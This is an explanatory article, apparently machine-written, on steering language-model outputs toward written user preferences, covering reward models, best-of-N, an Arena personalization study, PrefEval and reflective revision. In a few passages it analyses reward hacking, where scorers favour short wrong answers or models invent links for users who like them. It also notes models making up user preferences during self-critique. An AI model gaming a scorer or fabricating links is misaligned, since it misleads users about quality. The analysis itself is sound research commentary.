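# Steering language model generation with written preferences

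## Background: generating text toward a written preference

Large language models write text by predicting what comes next. Developers first train them on huge amounts of text, then tune them on human judgements so that their answers suit most people most of the time, though the answers fit any one person's preferences less closely. Someone who finds the answers too long can write "I prefer the response to be concise", and that sentence can then serve as the goal of generation. Methods range from including the sentence with the question to retraining the model on many such sentences.

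The stated preference, written z in formulas, is the sentence that expresses the preference. The policy model is the language model that writes the responses. A scorer is anything that gives a response a number or a rank. Unguided sampling means drawing responses from the policy model given only the question, without selecting among them. It is the baseline that every steering method has to beat.

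### Sampling and temperature

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a question x and the tokens written so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again, until the draw lands on a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response y is the product of the probabilities along the way:

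$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here π stands for the policy model, and π(y|x) is the probability of response y given question x. Because the model draws at random at each step, the same question can get different answers.

A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at T = 1, they have 94% and 6% at T = 0.5, and 67% and 33% at T = 2. When T is near zero, the software picks the most likely token every time. A companion setting, top-p, excludes the least likely tokens. At top-p 0.9, the software draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%.

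Temperature controls how varied a model's answers are, but it cannot favour short answers over long ones, or plain ones over playful ones. In steering, it is mainly used to produce a range of answers for a scorer to choose from. Lambert suggests 0.7 to 1.0 for this in *Lecture 2* of a course on tuning language models. However, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *Fixing the Broken Compass* that selection by a trained scorer got worse on mathematics problems as the temperature rose. Some recent commercial models no longer offer the setting, so their users have to steer with words. Claude Opus 4.7 ignores it, according to OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many models. LiteLLM, a similar tool, lists an error for any non-default value with Claude Fable 5.1.

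### Why the typical answer comes back

Jiang and colleagues, in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They described the answers as two clusters, a dominant one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), repeated the exercise with 15 newer models at temperature 1.0, and had a language model label what each of the 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. A weaver appeared in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. Fires, trains, glaciers and a couple of dozen other images were rarer. Some answers offered several metaphors, so the shares overlap. Many of the less common images came from five models that tended to list several options. Among the 617 answers that gave only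 one metaphor, 85.1% used the river.

The two papers disagree about whether this deserves the name "hivemind". Neither has a human baseline to settle it, and people have also called time a river since Heraclitus. The rarer answers are the useful part of the finding for steering, because if a model already produces one occasionally, a better prompt can make it more common or a good scorer can select it. Schaeffer and colleagues tested prompting by rewording the request in five ways across twelve topics. One version cast the model as a poet who avoids clichés. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. The shift is real but hard to interpret, because the share of unclassifiable answers roughly doubled, the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and nobody measured whether the metaphors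 were any good.

An expert and a beginner may type the same question but need different explanations. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025) use this example in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* to argue that no single tuning fits everyone. They write the goal as a reward r(x, y, u) that depends on the user u as well as on the question x and the response y. Learning this function from a person's past behaviour is hard because most people leave too little feedback. Users can avoid this problem by writing down what they prefer, if they are willing and able to put it into words.

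An invented case makes it possible to follow the arithmetic. Asked some factual question without guidance, a model gives

- a long correct answer 60% of the time,
- a long wrong answer 10% of the time,
- a short correct answer 20% of the time,
- a short wrong answer 10% of the time.

The user wants a concise answer, and presumably a correct one. Unguided sampling produces such an answer one time in five. Lowering the temperature will probably reduce that rate, because it favours the most common output, which here is the long answer.

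### Three places for the preference to act

The simplest place is the prompt. Ye and Ng (2024), in *Preference-Guided Reflective Sampling for Aligning Language Models*, append z to the question and sample from π(y|x, z) instead of π(y|x). The model's parameters stay the same, and only the text in front of it changes. Their notation also gives a way to think about what happens when z is missing. Leaving aside the revision step that they add, they write the unguided distribution as a sum over possible preferences:

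$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z)\, \pi(y \mid x, z)$$

On this picture, an unguided answer comes from a blend of the answers that different askers would want. Suppose a quarter of askers want brevity. The model would give them a short correct answer half the time if they said so, and would give everyone else one a tenth of the time. The blend then gives a short correct answer with probability 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1, or 20%, as in the invented case. Stating the preference for brevity selects one component of the blend and raises the probability to 50%. This picture explains why one added sentence can change the odds so much, although a trained network does not literally carry out the sum.

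The preference can also be an input to the scorer. Ye and Ng write the score as R(x, z, y), the value of response y to question x for someone who wants z. A scorer picks among responses the policy model has already sampled and doesn't change that model's probabilities, so it can't help when none of the responses fits the preference.

Revision can get past that limit. The model comments on how a draft falls short of z, then writes a new version using both the draft and the comments. The new version may be a response that the model would almost never produce by plain sampling. It may also contain new mistakes, so Ye and Ng score the revised versions together with the originals and keep the one with the highest score.

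These options can be combined freely, and training can build any of them into the model. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) groups the field's methods by whether they use a score during training, while choosing an output, or after a draft exists.

### Reward models and the unwritten average

Most scorers in use are reward models, which are language models trained to score a response with a single number. They are trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a human or AI annotator has picked the better one in each pair. In an example from Lambert, the prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. The annotator picks the response that names Rayleigh scattering over one that ends by calling it "basically just physics".

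Turning such choices into numbers takes an assumption about how choices come about. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Each item i has a hidden strength $p_i$, and the chance that a judge picks i over j is $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. Write each strength as $e^{r}$, where the score r can be any number, and divide the top and bottom of the fraction by the strength of i. The chance then depends only on d, the lead of i's score over j's:

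$$\sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}, \qquad d = r_i - r_j$$

Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, over all pairs,

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

The loss for a pair is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. In practice, developers attach a small output layer to a language model, which outputs one number at the last token, and train for a single pass through the data because the model tends to overfit with more.

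The loss does not record who made each choice or what they wanted. Suppose 100 annotators compare a long and a short answer, both correct, and 70 choose the long one. The loss is smallest when σ(d) = 0.7, where d is the long answer's reward minus the short answer's, so d = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The 30 votes for the short answer only reduce this margin. The reward model then ranks the long answer first for every user.

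In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert says that this one number reflects helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, as well as the annotator's culture and the layout of the labelling screen. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in 1947 that a single utility function can represent a person's preferences if those preferences meet conditions such as transitivity (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). Lambert thinks essentially none of the conditions hold for annotators, whose preferences drift during the work and depend on how the comparison is framed. The single number is still useful, and it represents an average taste that nobody wrote down.

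A user could paste "be concise" into the reward model's prompt, but whether the score then changes in the right way depends on the training pairs. If annotators rarely compared the same two responses under opposite preferences, training did little to make the score depend on the stated preference. Developers can build pairs that teach this dependence. One recipe in Lambert's lecture samples a description of the ocean twice, with and without an instruction to write in lowercase, and marks the lowercase version as chosen. A principle-following reward model, which takes a written standard as input and scores responses by it, extends this idea from narrow checks to standards in general. The other common option is a judge, a general language model instructed to evaluate responses. It needs no training pairs, though Lambert notes that judges tend to do worse than trained reward models on tests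 of scoring.

### Reward against distance from the original model

With a scorer in hand, one could simply look for the response with the highest score. The trouble is that the scorer is only a stand-in for what the user wants, and a hard enough search will turn up responses that exploit its errors. The standard remedy adds a charge for moving away from the original model. The system looks for a new distribution π′ that maximises

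$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi'}\big[R(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi)$$

The first term is the average score. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far π′ has moved from π:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi'}\left[\log \frac{\pi'(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as π′ puts weight on responses that the original model rarely gave. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, and β sets the penalty per nat. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that a small divergence is desirable because it means the model largely keeps the abilities it had.

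The problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(R(x, y)/\beta\big)$$

The new distribution multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows with its score, then rescales the results to add up to one. In the invented case, suppose the scorer gives 1 to a short correct answer and 0 to anything else. The share of short correct answers then rises from 20% to 40% at β = 1, 65% at β = 0.5 and 93% at β = 0.25. A response with zero probability under the original model still has zero probability afterwards, however high its score.

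Putting the stated preference into both factors gives π(y|x, z) exp(R(x, z, y)/β). If the prompt has raised the short correct answer to 50%, even the mild setting β = 1 raises it further to 73%. The divergence here is measured from the prompted model, so the objective does not penalize the change caused by the prompt itself.

### Best-of-N

Nobody can list every possible response and reweight it, so practical methods approximate this solution. Reinforcement learning approximates it by changing the model's parameters. Best-of-N leaves the parameters unchanged and instead samples N responses independently, then keeps the one the scorer rates highest. This requires generating N full responses for every answer the user sees.

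The resulting distribution has a simple form. For best-of-N to return y, all N draws must score no higher than y, and they must not all score lower. Beirami and colleagues therefore write its probability as

$$\pi^{(N)}(y \mid x) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N$$

where F(y) is the chance that a single draw scores at most as high as y, and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores strictly lower.

The divergence of best-of-N from the original model is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N. For years, papers gave this expression as the exact value, until Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. It equals 0.64 nats at N = 4, 1.84 at N = 16 and 4.55 at N = 256, and each doubling of N adds at most about 0.7. Their counterexample to exactness is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-16 returns the better one almost every time, but the divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or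 0.69 nats, because selection can at most double an output's probability. The bound is close to the true divergence when every individual response is improbable, as is usual with long texts.

They also showed that the selected response beats a fresh unguided draw at most N/(N + 1) of the time, according to the same scorer. That is 80% at N = 4 and 94% at N = 16, so most of the possible gain comes at small N. In earlier experiments they cite, best-of-N traded off wins against divergence at least as well as reinforcement learning. It remains a standard method despite the compute it requires.

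### "Concise", worked through

Suppose an ideal scorer applies the preference "concise" as the user meant it, ranking the short correct answer first, the long correct answer second and wrong answers last. Best-of-4 then fails to return a short correct answer only if none of the four draws is one, which happens with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%. The user gets the wanted answer 59% of the time, up from 20% with a single draw.

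If the preference is also included in the prompt, and this alone raises the chance that each sample is a short correct answer to 50%, the chance that all four samples miss drops to 0.5⁴. The success rate then reaches 94%. Without the preference in the prompt, the same ideal scorer would need 13 samples to do as well. The two methods help each other because the prompt makes suitable candidates more likely and the scorer selects one.

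All of this depends on the scorer. The table shows what best-of-4 returns from the unprompted model under the ideal scorer and two flawed ones. The average-taste scorer ignores z and ranks the long correct answer above the short one, as the 70 annotators did. The shortness-only scorer checks only length and picks at random among answers of equal length.

| Answer | Unguided | Ideal scorer | Average taste | Shortness only |
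|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, correct | 20% | 59.0% | 2.4% | 50.7% |
| Long, correct | 60% | 40.8% | 97.4% | 20.6% |
| Short, wrong | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 25.3% |
| Long, wrong | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 3.4% |
| Divergence from unguided (nats) | 0 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

The average-taste scorer removes nearly all the errors, but also nearly all the answers that this user asked for. Someone who wants brevity would do better with no selection. The bottom row shows that all three scorers move the output about equally far from the original model, so a limit on KL divergence cannot distinguish a helpful change from a harmful one.

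Shortness-only gives the user a short, correct answer half the time, up from 20%, but it also raises the share of wrong answers from 20% to 29%. Drawing more samples makes this worse. As N grows, nearly all the chosen answers are short, and a third of short answers are wrong, so the share of wrong answers approaches a third. The score keeps rising even so. A rise in the score without a matching rise in what the user wanted is called reward hacking.

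The results get much worse if the wrong short answers are a few words shorter than the correct ones, perhaps because they skip a necessary qualification. The scorer then ranks the wrong answers first. Best-of-4 returns a short wrong answer 34% of the time. Best-of-16 returns one 81% of the time and the short correct answer only 18% of the time, less often than with no steering. Real reward models have a related weakness. On mathematics problems, Li and colleagues found that the highest-scoring wrong answers were mostly rare ones that turn up only when the system draws many samples.

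## Stating the preference in the prompt: an experiment with Arena users' tastes

In the invented case, adding "concise" to the prompt raised the chance of a short correct answer from 20% to 50% by assumption. Researchers have to measure whether a written preference changes real answers that much, and whether the people who hold the preference then like the answers better. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) estimated people's tastes from their votes on Arena, turned simulated users' tastes into written instructions, and calculated how much better the resulting answers suited those users.

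### From votes to tastes

Arena is a website where a visitor types a prompt and reads answers from two anonymous models chosen at random. The visitor can pick one answer, declare a tie, or reject both as bad. Fradkin and colleagues used 128,317 English-language comparisons from 2024 and 2025, and held out a tenth for testing. They described each answer by thirteen features, such as its length, its number of bold passages, and whether it contained a table, an emoji or a link. A language model, GLM 5.2, graded each answer's factual accuracy from 0 to 10.

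Unlike an ordinary reward model, the choice model that the authors fitted gives an answer a score that depends on the user. Leaving out terms for the language model's general attributes and for the answer's place on the screen, the value of model m's answer to prompt p for user i is

$$V_{ipm} = \beta_{ip} \cdot x_{pm} + \delta_m - \beta^A_{ip}\, L(s_{pm})$$

Here x lists the answer's thirteen features, and β holds the user's weight on each. δ is any lasting appeal of the language model that the rest of the formula does not explain. L(s) is the loss from an accuracy grade of s instead of a perfect 10, and βᴬ is the user's weight on accuracy. If the user does not reject both answers, the chance of picking A over B is σ(V_A − V_B), with the same σ as in the Bradley–Terry model. V is measured in logits, so a lead of one logit again means a 73% chance of being picked.

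The weights on the features have three parts:

$$\beta_{ip} = \beta_0 + B h_p + \nu_i$$

The first part is the average taste. The second adjusts it for the kind of prompt, which is summarised by three numbers, h. The third, ν, is the user's deviation from the average. The written instructions come from ν.

The experiment used pooled votes and did not track individual voters, so it could estimate how widely tastes vary but not what any one person likes. This estimate is possible because divided tastes make votes harder to predict. If half of all voters love links and half hate them, a link makes no difference on average but decides many votes. When only one of two answers has a link, the answer that is better in other ways therefore wins less reliably. Voters whose tastes change from day to day would produce the same pattern, and the method cannot tell the two explanations apart. The steering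 results depend on the assumption that tastes differ between people and that these differences last.

By these estimates, Arena users' tastes differ widely. A user with average tastes picks an answer with a table over an otherwise identical one without it 54% of the time, but 42% of users prefer the one without, and 46% dislike emoji. Links divide users most, with an average effect near zero and a standard deviation of 1.5 logits. Users agree more about length, and only 9% prefer shorter answers when everything else is equal.

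### From tastes to instructions

The experiment used 100 profiles chosen from 20,000 simulated users, who were drawn from the estimated distribution and sorted by their taste for length. The profiles were spread evenly along that ordering. For each profile, the largest deviations in ν, up to four, became ready-made sentences in the prompt if they exceeded 0.35 logits in either direction. The profiles had three instructions on average. The first profile's instructions were for a short answer with measured claims and no links or emojis.

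The procedure measures how far a user's taste deviates from the average, not from indifference. For the average user, making an answer one standard deviation longer raises the preference for it by 0.39 logits. A user with a deviation of −0.36 therefore still likes length very slightly, but their prompt includes an instruction to keep answers short. People who write their own preferences would be unlikely to ask for short answers when they slightly prefer long ones.

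Gemini 2.5 Pro then answered 100 Arena prompts, once without instructions and once for each profile. Each answer's value to the user was computed from the formula, using the answer's measured features and an accuracy grade from GLM 5.2. A steered answer beat a fresh unguided one 68% of the time under the tastes of the user it was written for. The average gain was 1.1 logits, which would mean a 75% win rate if every case gained equally. The actual rate was lower because the gains were uneven, and extra logits add little to a win that is already nearly certain.

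Judged by the average user's tastes, the same steered answers won 49% of the time. Judged by the tastes of a different profile, their average gain was −0.01 logits. So the instructions made answers fit one person better without making them better in general. The result does not depend on Gemini, since steered answers from five other models beat the same model's unguided answers 67% to 71% of the time.

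The experiment compared steering with routing, which collects answers from several models and serves the one that best fits the user's tastes. The router is given the simulated user's exact tastes, so it is an ideal scorer for that user. The table compares every policy with a single unguided answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the last column repeats the calculation with the value of links set to zero for every user.

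| Policy | Answers generated | Win rate | Win rate if links are worth nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, steered | 1 | 68% | 61% |
| Routing across ten models | 10 | 65% | 64% |
| Routing across six models, two unguided answers each | 12 | 65% | – |
| Model chosen for the user in advance, then steered | 1 | 72% | – |
| Routing across six models' unguided and steered answers | 12 | 77% | 71% |

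One steered answer did about as well as the best of ten unguided answers from different models. Choosing among ten unguided answers from Gemini alone did worse, at 61%, though on a much larger set of prompts. Even a perfect scorer can only choose from the answers it receives, and the instructions lead the models to give answers they rarely give unprompted. The combined policy's 77% also comes from the instructions rather than from having more answers to choose from, since choosing among twelve unguided answers reached only 65%.

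### What the win rates rest on

No person voted on a steered answer; every win is a prediction from the fitted choice model. The same taste numbers were used to write the instructions and score the results, so if a profile favors tables and Gemini adds one on request, the profile's score rises by construction. The experiment does show that Gemini followed the instructions often enough to matter, and that its graded accuracy hardly changed when it did. The size of the benefit depends on how well the choice model predicts real votes. The model did fairly well on held-out comparisons but was somewhat overconfident about the most lopsided ones, which are the kind steering is meant to produce.

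The links are the weakest part of the result, and they supply 42% of Gemini's gain. For a user whose liking for links is one standard deviation above average, a link adds about 1.4 logits, which is more than an average user loses when the accuracy grade falls from 10 to 3. The choice model gives a link this value whether or not it works, and Fradkin and colleagues acknowledge that some of the links added by steering may not. A model that invents web addresses for a user who likes links would therefore score well, which is reward hacking. If links are given no value, steering still wins 61% of the time. That figure is safer to rely on, although it puts steering slightly behind routing.

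Nearly all the gain came from links, emoji, tables and length, which are easy to request and count. None of the thirteen features corresponds to a preference such as "no games, please" or "explain this to a beginner", so the experiment gives little guidance about preferences of that kind.

The experiment also started from exact knowledge of each simulated user's tastes. When the tastes were instead estimated from 40 simulated choices per user, steering kept 63% of its gain. A real user can skip those 40 choices by writing the preference down, but what people write may not match what they would vote for, and the experiment didn't measure that difference.

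### How long a stated preference lasts

In the Arena experiment, the instructions came in the same prompt as the question. In an ordinary chat, a user may mention a preference once and then talk about other things for an hour. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces PrefEval, a test for this situation. In one example, a user mentions disliking jazz and later asks for ideas for a trip to New Orleans, where the standard list of attractions includes jazz venues.

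PrefEval has 1,000 such pairs of a preference and a later question, on 20 everyday topics. The authors chose each question so that a generic answer would probably violate the preference, which makes it hard for a model to pass by luck. Every preference comes in three forms:

- The explicit form is a single sentence from the user.
- In the choice-based form, the user accepts or rejects options that the model offers, and the preference has to be inferred from those choices.
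- In the persona-driven form, the user reveals the preference in one sentence of a four-to-eight-turn conversation that is mainly about something else.

The authors inserted up to about 100,000 tokens of unrelated exchanges from real chat logs between the preference and the question. Claude 3 Sonnet judged whether each answer violated the preference, acknowledged it, made up a different one, and was helpful. The authors reviewed 200 of these judgements by hand and found 5% wrong.

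When almost nothing separated an explicit preference from the final answer, the models followed it about 80% of the time. After five turns the rate was below 30%, and over longer conversations it fell close to zero. Another test added a sentence before the final answer reminding the model to consider the user's earlier preference. The next table gives the share of answers that followed an explicit preference about restaurants, for the strongest models tested.

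| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

The reminder does not repeat the preference, so Gemini's jump from 7% to 91% means the model could still find the preference after ten turns but did not apply it unprompted. A multiple-choice version of the test supports this. After about 3,000 tokens, six older models picked the one suitable option out of four 42% to 74% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. At 300 turns the reminder no longer helped Claude or Gemini, which suggests they could no longer find the preference. It still helped o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers.

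Zhao and colleagues also had models criticise and revise their own answers, but the one-sentence reminder worked better. A critique cannot enforce a preference that the model has failed to find, and on the multiple-choice questions some models that had lost track of the preference invented one during the critique and switched options more or less at random. For most models the best method was retrieval, in which separate software finds the earlier exchanges most similar to the question and puts them back into the prompt. Prompting also led models to make up preferences more often, and Claude 3 Sonnet sometimes declined to answer on the grounds that it lacked the context.

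Counterintuitively, models followed a preference more often when the conversation also contained other preferences, even contradictory ones. In the contradictory cases, the experiment tested only whether the model followed the more recent preference. The paper offers an untested guess that repeated talk of preferences makes a model pay more attention to all of them.

Fine-tuning also helped a small model, Mistral 7B, follow preferences. It was trained on 80% of the topics, with up to ten unrelated turns between preference and question. On the remaining topics it followed preferences better than it had with retrieval, and the improvement held in conversations of 70 turns. Janus, a model trained to obey preferences in its system message (the standing instructions that precede a chat), takes the same approach much further.

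All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. Researchers still use PrefEval to compare methods, including REAR, which scores answers with the model's own probabilities. Users can easily apply the practical lesson by restating a preference next to the question it should affect.

### Preferences and the developer's own rules

An instruction with more authority may override even a preference that the model has detected. OpenAI sets out its ranking of authority in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, reorganised the document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries,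 developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. If a tutoring company has told the model never to give final answers, the model should not follow a pupil's request for "just the answer, please".

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found this order of authority essentially unchanged, so an earlier explanation of it still applies. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) separates hard rules from defaults. No user or developer can lift a hard rule, such as the one against helping someone make a bomb. Defaults apply only until someone asks for something else. For example, the model should normally avoid abuse but should generally go along with a user who asks to be roasted.

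A hint from the user is enough to change the defaults for tone, length and format, but the defaults for truthfulness and objectivity can change only on an explicit request, because OpenAI does not want them to drift without the user noticing. The October update went further on style, removing most of the detailed guidance so that style adapts to what people prefer, but it kept the stricter treatment of objectivity. A user may ask for a one-sided case, but the model should not supply one just because it guesses that the user would enjoy it.

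This distinction matters when software infers preferences from behaviour, as in the Arena experiment. Under OpenAI's rules, a platform's model could start using tables because a user's past votes favour them, but it could not loosen its standards of truth on the same basis, even though the fitted choice model implies that 16% of users give accuracy no weight.

The update also covers cases where the literal request and the user's interests seem to diverge. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns equally against a model that follows instructions only literally and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". In its example, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model may raise that possibility, but it should not treat its prediction as a decision the user has already made. By the same reasoning, a model asked for one line on a medicine could mention that a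 single line leaves out a warning, and let the user choose. Memories of earlier chats can inform an answer but should not override the details of the current request, so if a user has liked long explanations in the past, the model should still give a short one when asked.

These are statements of intent. OpenAI acknowledged in March that its models did not yet fully reflect the Spec, partly because training can lag behind changes to the text and cannot cover every situation. It acknowledged the gap again in October.

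## Sampling, feedback and revision: Preference-Guided Reflective Sampling

A model may satisfy only part of a written preference. Asked for a short answer with sources, it may write a short answer but leave out the sources. The system can then sample more answers, or show the model its best attempt and ask for a better one. Preference-Guided Reflective Sampling (PRS), which Ye and Ng presented in November 2024, combines these two approaches. Their experiments compare PRS with plain sampling, both guided by the preference and unguided, at the same number of responses per question.

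Most of the runs used descendants of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, both from 2023, and the newest models in the paper date from mid-2024. The gains may be smaller with today's models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that newer models gained less than older ones from making several independent attempts on all five of its benchmarks, though these were hard technical and medical tasks rather than tests of preference.

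### Sixteen samples, step by step

With a budget of N = 16, PRS works like this:

1. The system appends z to the question x and samples eight responses from π(y|x, z).
2. A reward model scores the eight, and the system picks the one with the highest score.
3. The policy model writes a critique of that response, listing where it misses z and what to change.
4. The policy model samples eight revisions. Each time, its prompt contains the question, the preference, the chosen response and the critique.
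5. The reward model scores the revisions, and the system returns the best of all sixteen responses.

The critique prompt instructs the model to act as an impartial judge and to tie each bullet point to a specific part of the answer. The same model writes the drafts, the critique and the revisions, so the reward model is the only external evaluator. Constitutional AI had already used written principles for critique and revision, but according to Ye and Ng it did not include them in the prompt for the first draft.

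In the paper's worked example, a user asks which visual aid is best for showing a timeline, and wants concise, accurate answers backed by reliable sources. The first response is a numbered list that starts with a timeline chart and has no citations. The critique is that each claim should have a source and the response should be broken into smaller sections. The revision keeps the list and adds a references section that links to Wikipedia's article "Timeline".

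That supplies the missing references. It does less for brevity, because neither of the two suggestions printed in the paper is to cut text, and a list of references adds length. The procedure also never opens the link, so an invented address could earn the same score. Links caused the same problem in the Arena experiment.

### When a revision is worth more than another draw

With a fixed number of samples, each revision means one fewer fresh draft. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only 5% of drafts are both brief and properly referenced, and that the scorer reliably identifies them. Sixteen independent drafts would include at least one such answer 56% of the time. If eight of the sixteen samples were revisions instead, the eight remaining drafts would include one only 34% of the time, and the revisions would have to make up the difference.

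If the critique identifies the problem and 30% of revisions get both parts right, PRS succeeds 96% of the time. If revisions are no better than fresh drafts, it succeeds 56% of the time, as before. If the critique misleads the model and only 1% of revisions succeed, the rate drops to 39%. PRS therefore helps only when seeing the draft makes the model more likely to produce the wanted answer than it was at the start.

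There is a theoretical reason to expect it often will. Yu, Di and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute*, treat a language model as a blend of answer styles, some concise and some elaborate, like the blend of askers' preferences described earlier. Putting a good answer into the prompt shifts the blend toward the style most likely to have produced that answer.

Take the earlier example, in which the quarter of askers who want brevity get a short correct answer half the time and everyone else a tenth of the time. If the prompt now includes one short correct answer, Bayes' rule raises the weight on the brevity-seekers from 25% to 62.5%:

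$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.5}{0.25 \times 0.5 + 0.75 \times 0.1} = 0.625$$

With one example in the prompt, the chance that the next answer is short and correct rises from 20% to 35%. With two it is 46%, and with more it approaches 50% but never passes it. Writing "be concise" raises the chance to 50% immediately, so on this account good examples convey the same preference as a written instruction, but more slowly.

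Under their assumptions, Yu and colleagues prove that the ceiling holds generally, so no amount of feeding answers back can make the best answer more likely than it is under the most favourable single style. If z has already selected the right style, this mechanism can add little. Any further benefit has to come from details that z's wording left open, or from the critique and editing, which the theory does not cover.

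Yu and colleagues tested the idea on five sets of maths and science problems, using two small Qwen3 models and no stated preference. Their method put earlier answers back into the prompt only if a reward model scored them above a threshold. It beat ordinary best-of-N, although on three of the five sets the simpler methods gradually caught up as the budget grew. Feeding back every answer was less stable.

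Ye and Ng tested revision more directly by counting how often the best revision outscored the best original draft. If revisions were no better than fresh drafts, and there were equal numbers of originals and revisions, this would happen half the time. It happened more often than that with Mistral 7B and a tuned Llama 2 13B, but less often with Tulu 2 13B, another Llama 2 derivative. For that model, a second batch of ordinary drafts would have produced a new best answer more often than revision did. Ye and Ng also report that originals and revisions together gave higher maximum rewards than either alone, but that is true of any two batches.

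### Four ways to spend the same budget

The sampling experiment compared four methods:

- Rand is unguided sampling repeated N times.
- PRand puts z in the prompt and samples N independent responses.
- Greedy also puts z in the prompt, but writes one response and then keeps revising whichever version has the highest score so far.
- PRS splits the budget evenly between drafts and revisions.

PRand and Greedy are the two extremes of one design, with PRand drawing all its samples in a single layer and Greedy drawing one sample in each of many layers. PRS can also use more than two layers, with a new critique of the current best response before each one. In a separate test on Llama 3 8B, increasing the number of layers to about four helped when N was 64 or 128, but a third layer brought no further benefit when N was 16, because layers with few samples leave too few chances to improve on the previous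 layer.

For the main comparison, Ye and Ng took 100 questions, drew between 8 and 128 responses to each, and averaged the three highest rewards per question. They repeated this with nine policy models. The preference was for responses that are "informative, precise, creative, detailed, relevant, and in-depth". PRand scored well above Rand, and PRS scored above both, with its lead growing as the number of responses increased. Greedy often fell behind PRS because it committed to one early draft. Writing a single draft and spending the rest of the budget on revisions also did worse than the even split.

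The written critique was the least dependable part. When the researchers removed it and asked models only to improve the draft in line with z, some scored lower and others did as well or better. The method beat the baselines with or without the critique. Much of the gain must therefore come from seeing a strong draft, and the critique is mainly useful as a record of why the answer changed.

A critique helps only if it identifies the right fault. *RefineBench* (2025) is a benchmark that lets researchers vary how much feedback a model gets before it revises. *Seq@K* (2026) summarises the results as showing that models improved little when they refined their answers on their own, but that targeted feedback brought the strongest ones close to a perfect score. PRS uses the harder condition, since the policy model has to find the faults in its own work.

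### What an equal budget leaves out

Ye and Ng define an equal budget as an equal number of responses, so the budget does not count the critique or the extra text the model reads for each revision.

This kind of accounting can be misleading. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) counted every token that several reasoning methods generated and compared each method with a simple baseline that used the same number of tokens to answer the question repeatedly and return the most common answer. The tests used maths problems and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer for three rounds, scored below the baseline in all six settings. With the 7B model, it scored 3.6 points lower on school maths and 6.3 points lower on competition maths.

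This objection applies less to PRS. It generates one critique for every sixteen responses, so even a critique as long as a full response adds only about 6% to the generated text, and the version without a critique adds nothing. PRS adds more to the input text, since each of the eight revision prompts contains the draft and the critique. It also takes longer than sampling sixteen answers in parallel, because the revisions can't start until the drafts are scored.

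A bigger difference is that Self-Refine relies on the model to judge its own work, and those judgments can be useless. Mirzaei also tested Reflexion, which retries only when the model rates its answer as wrong. The 1.5B model rated every answer as correct, so it never retried. PRS always revises and uses a separate reward model to judge the results. Yu and colleagues also used an outside scorer, and they did see gains on maths. Revision seems to work better when something other than the writer chooses the draft to build on, though no single experiment here isolates that effect.

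Ye and Ng did not test reasoning tasks, where they expected that models might struggle to improve their own answers. Mirzaei's simple baseline of picking the most common answer can't be used for open-ended writing, because sixteen funny answers to the same question have no most common one.

### Training on each method's samples

Generating sixteen responses for every question takes a lot of computation, so Ye and Ng also used these responses as training data. The aim was for the trained model to give a good answer while generating only one response.

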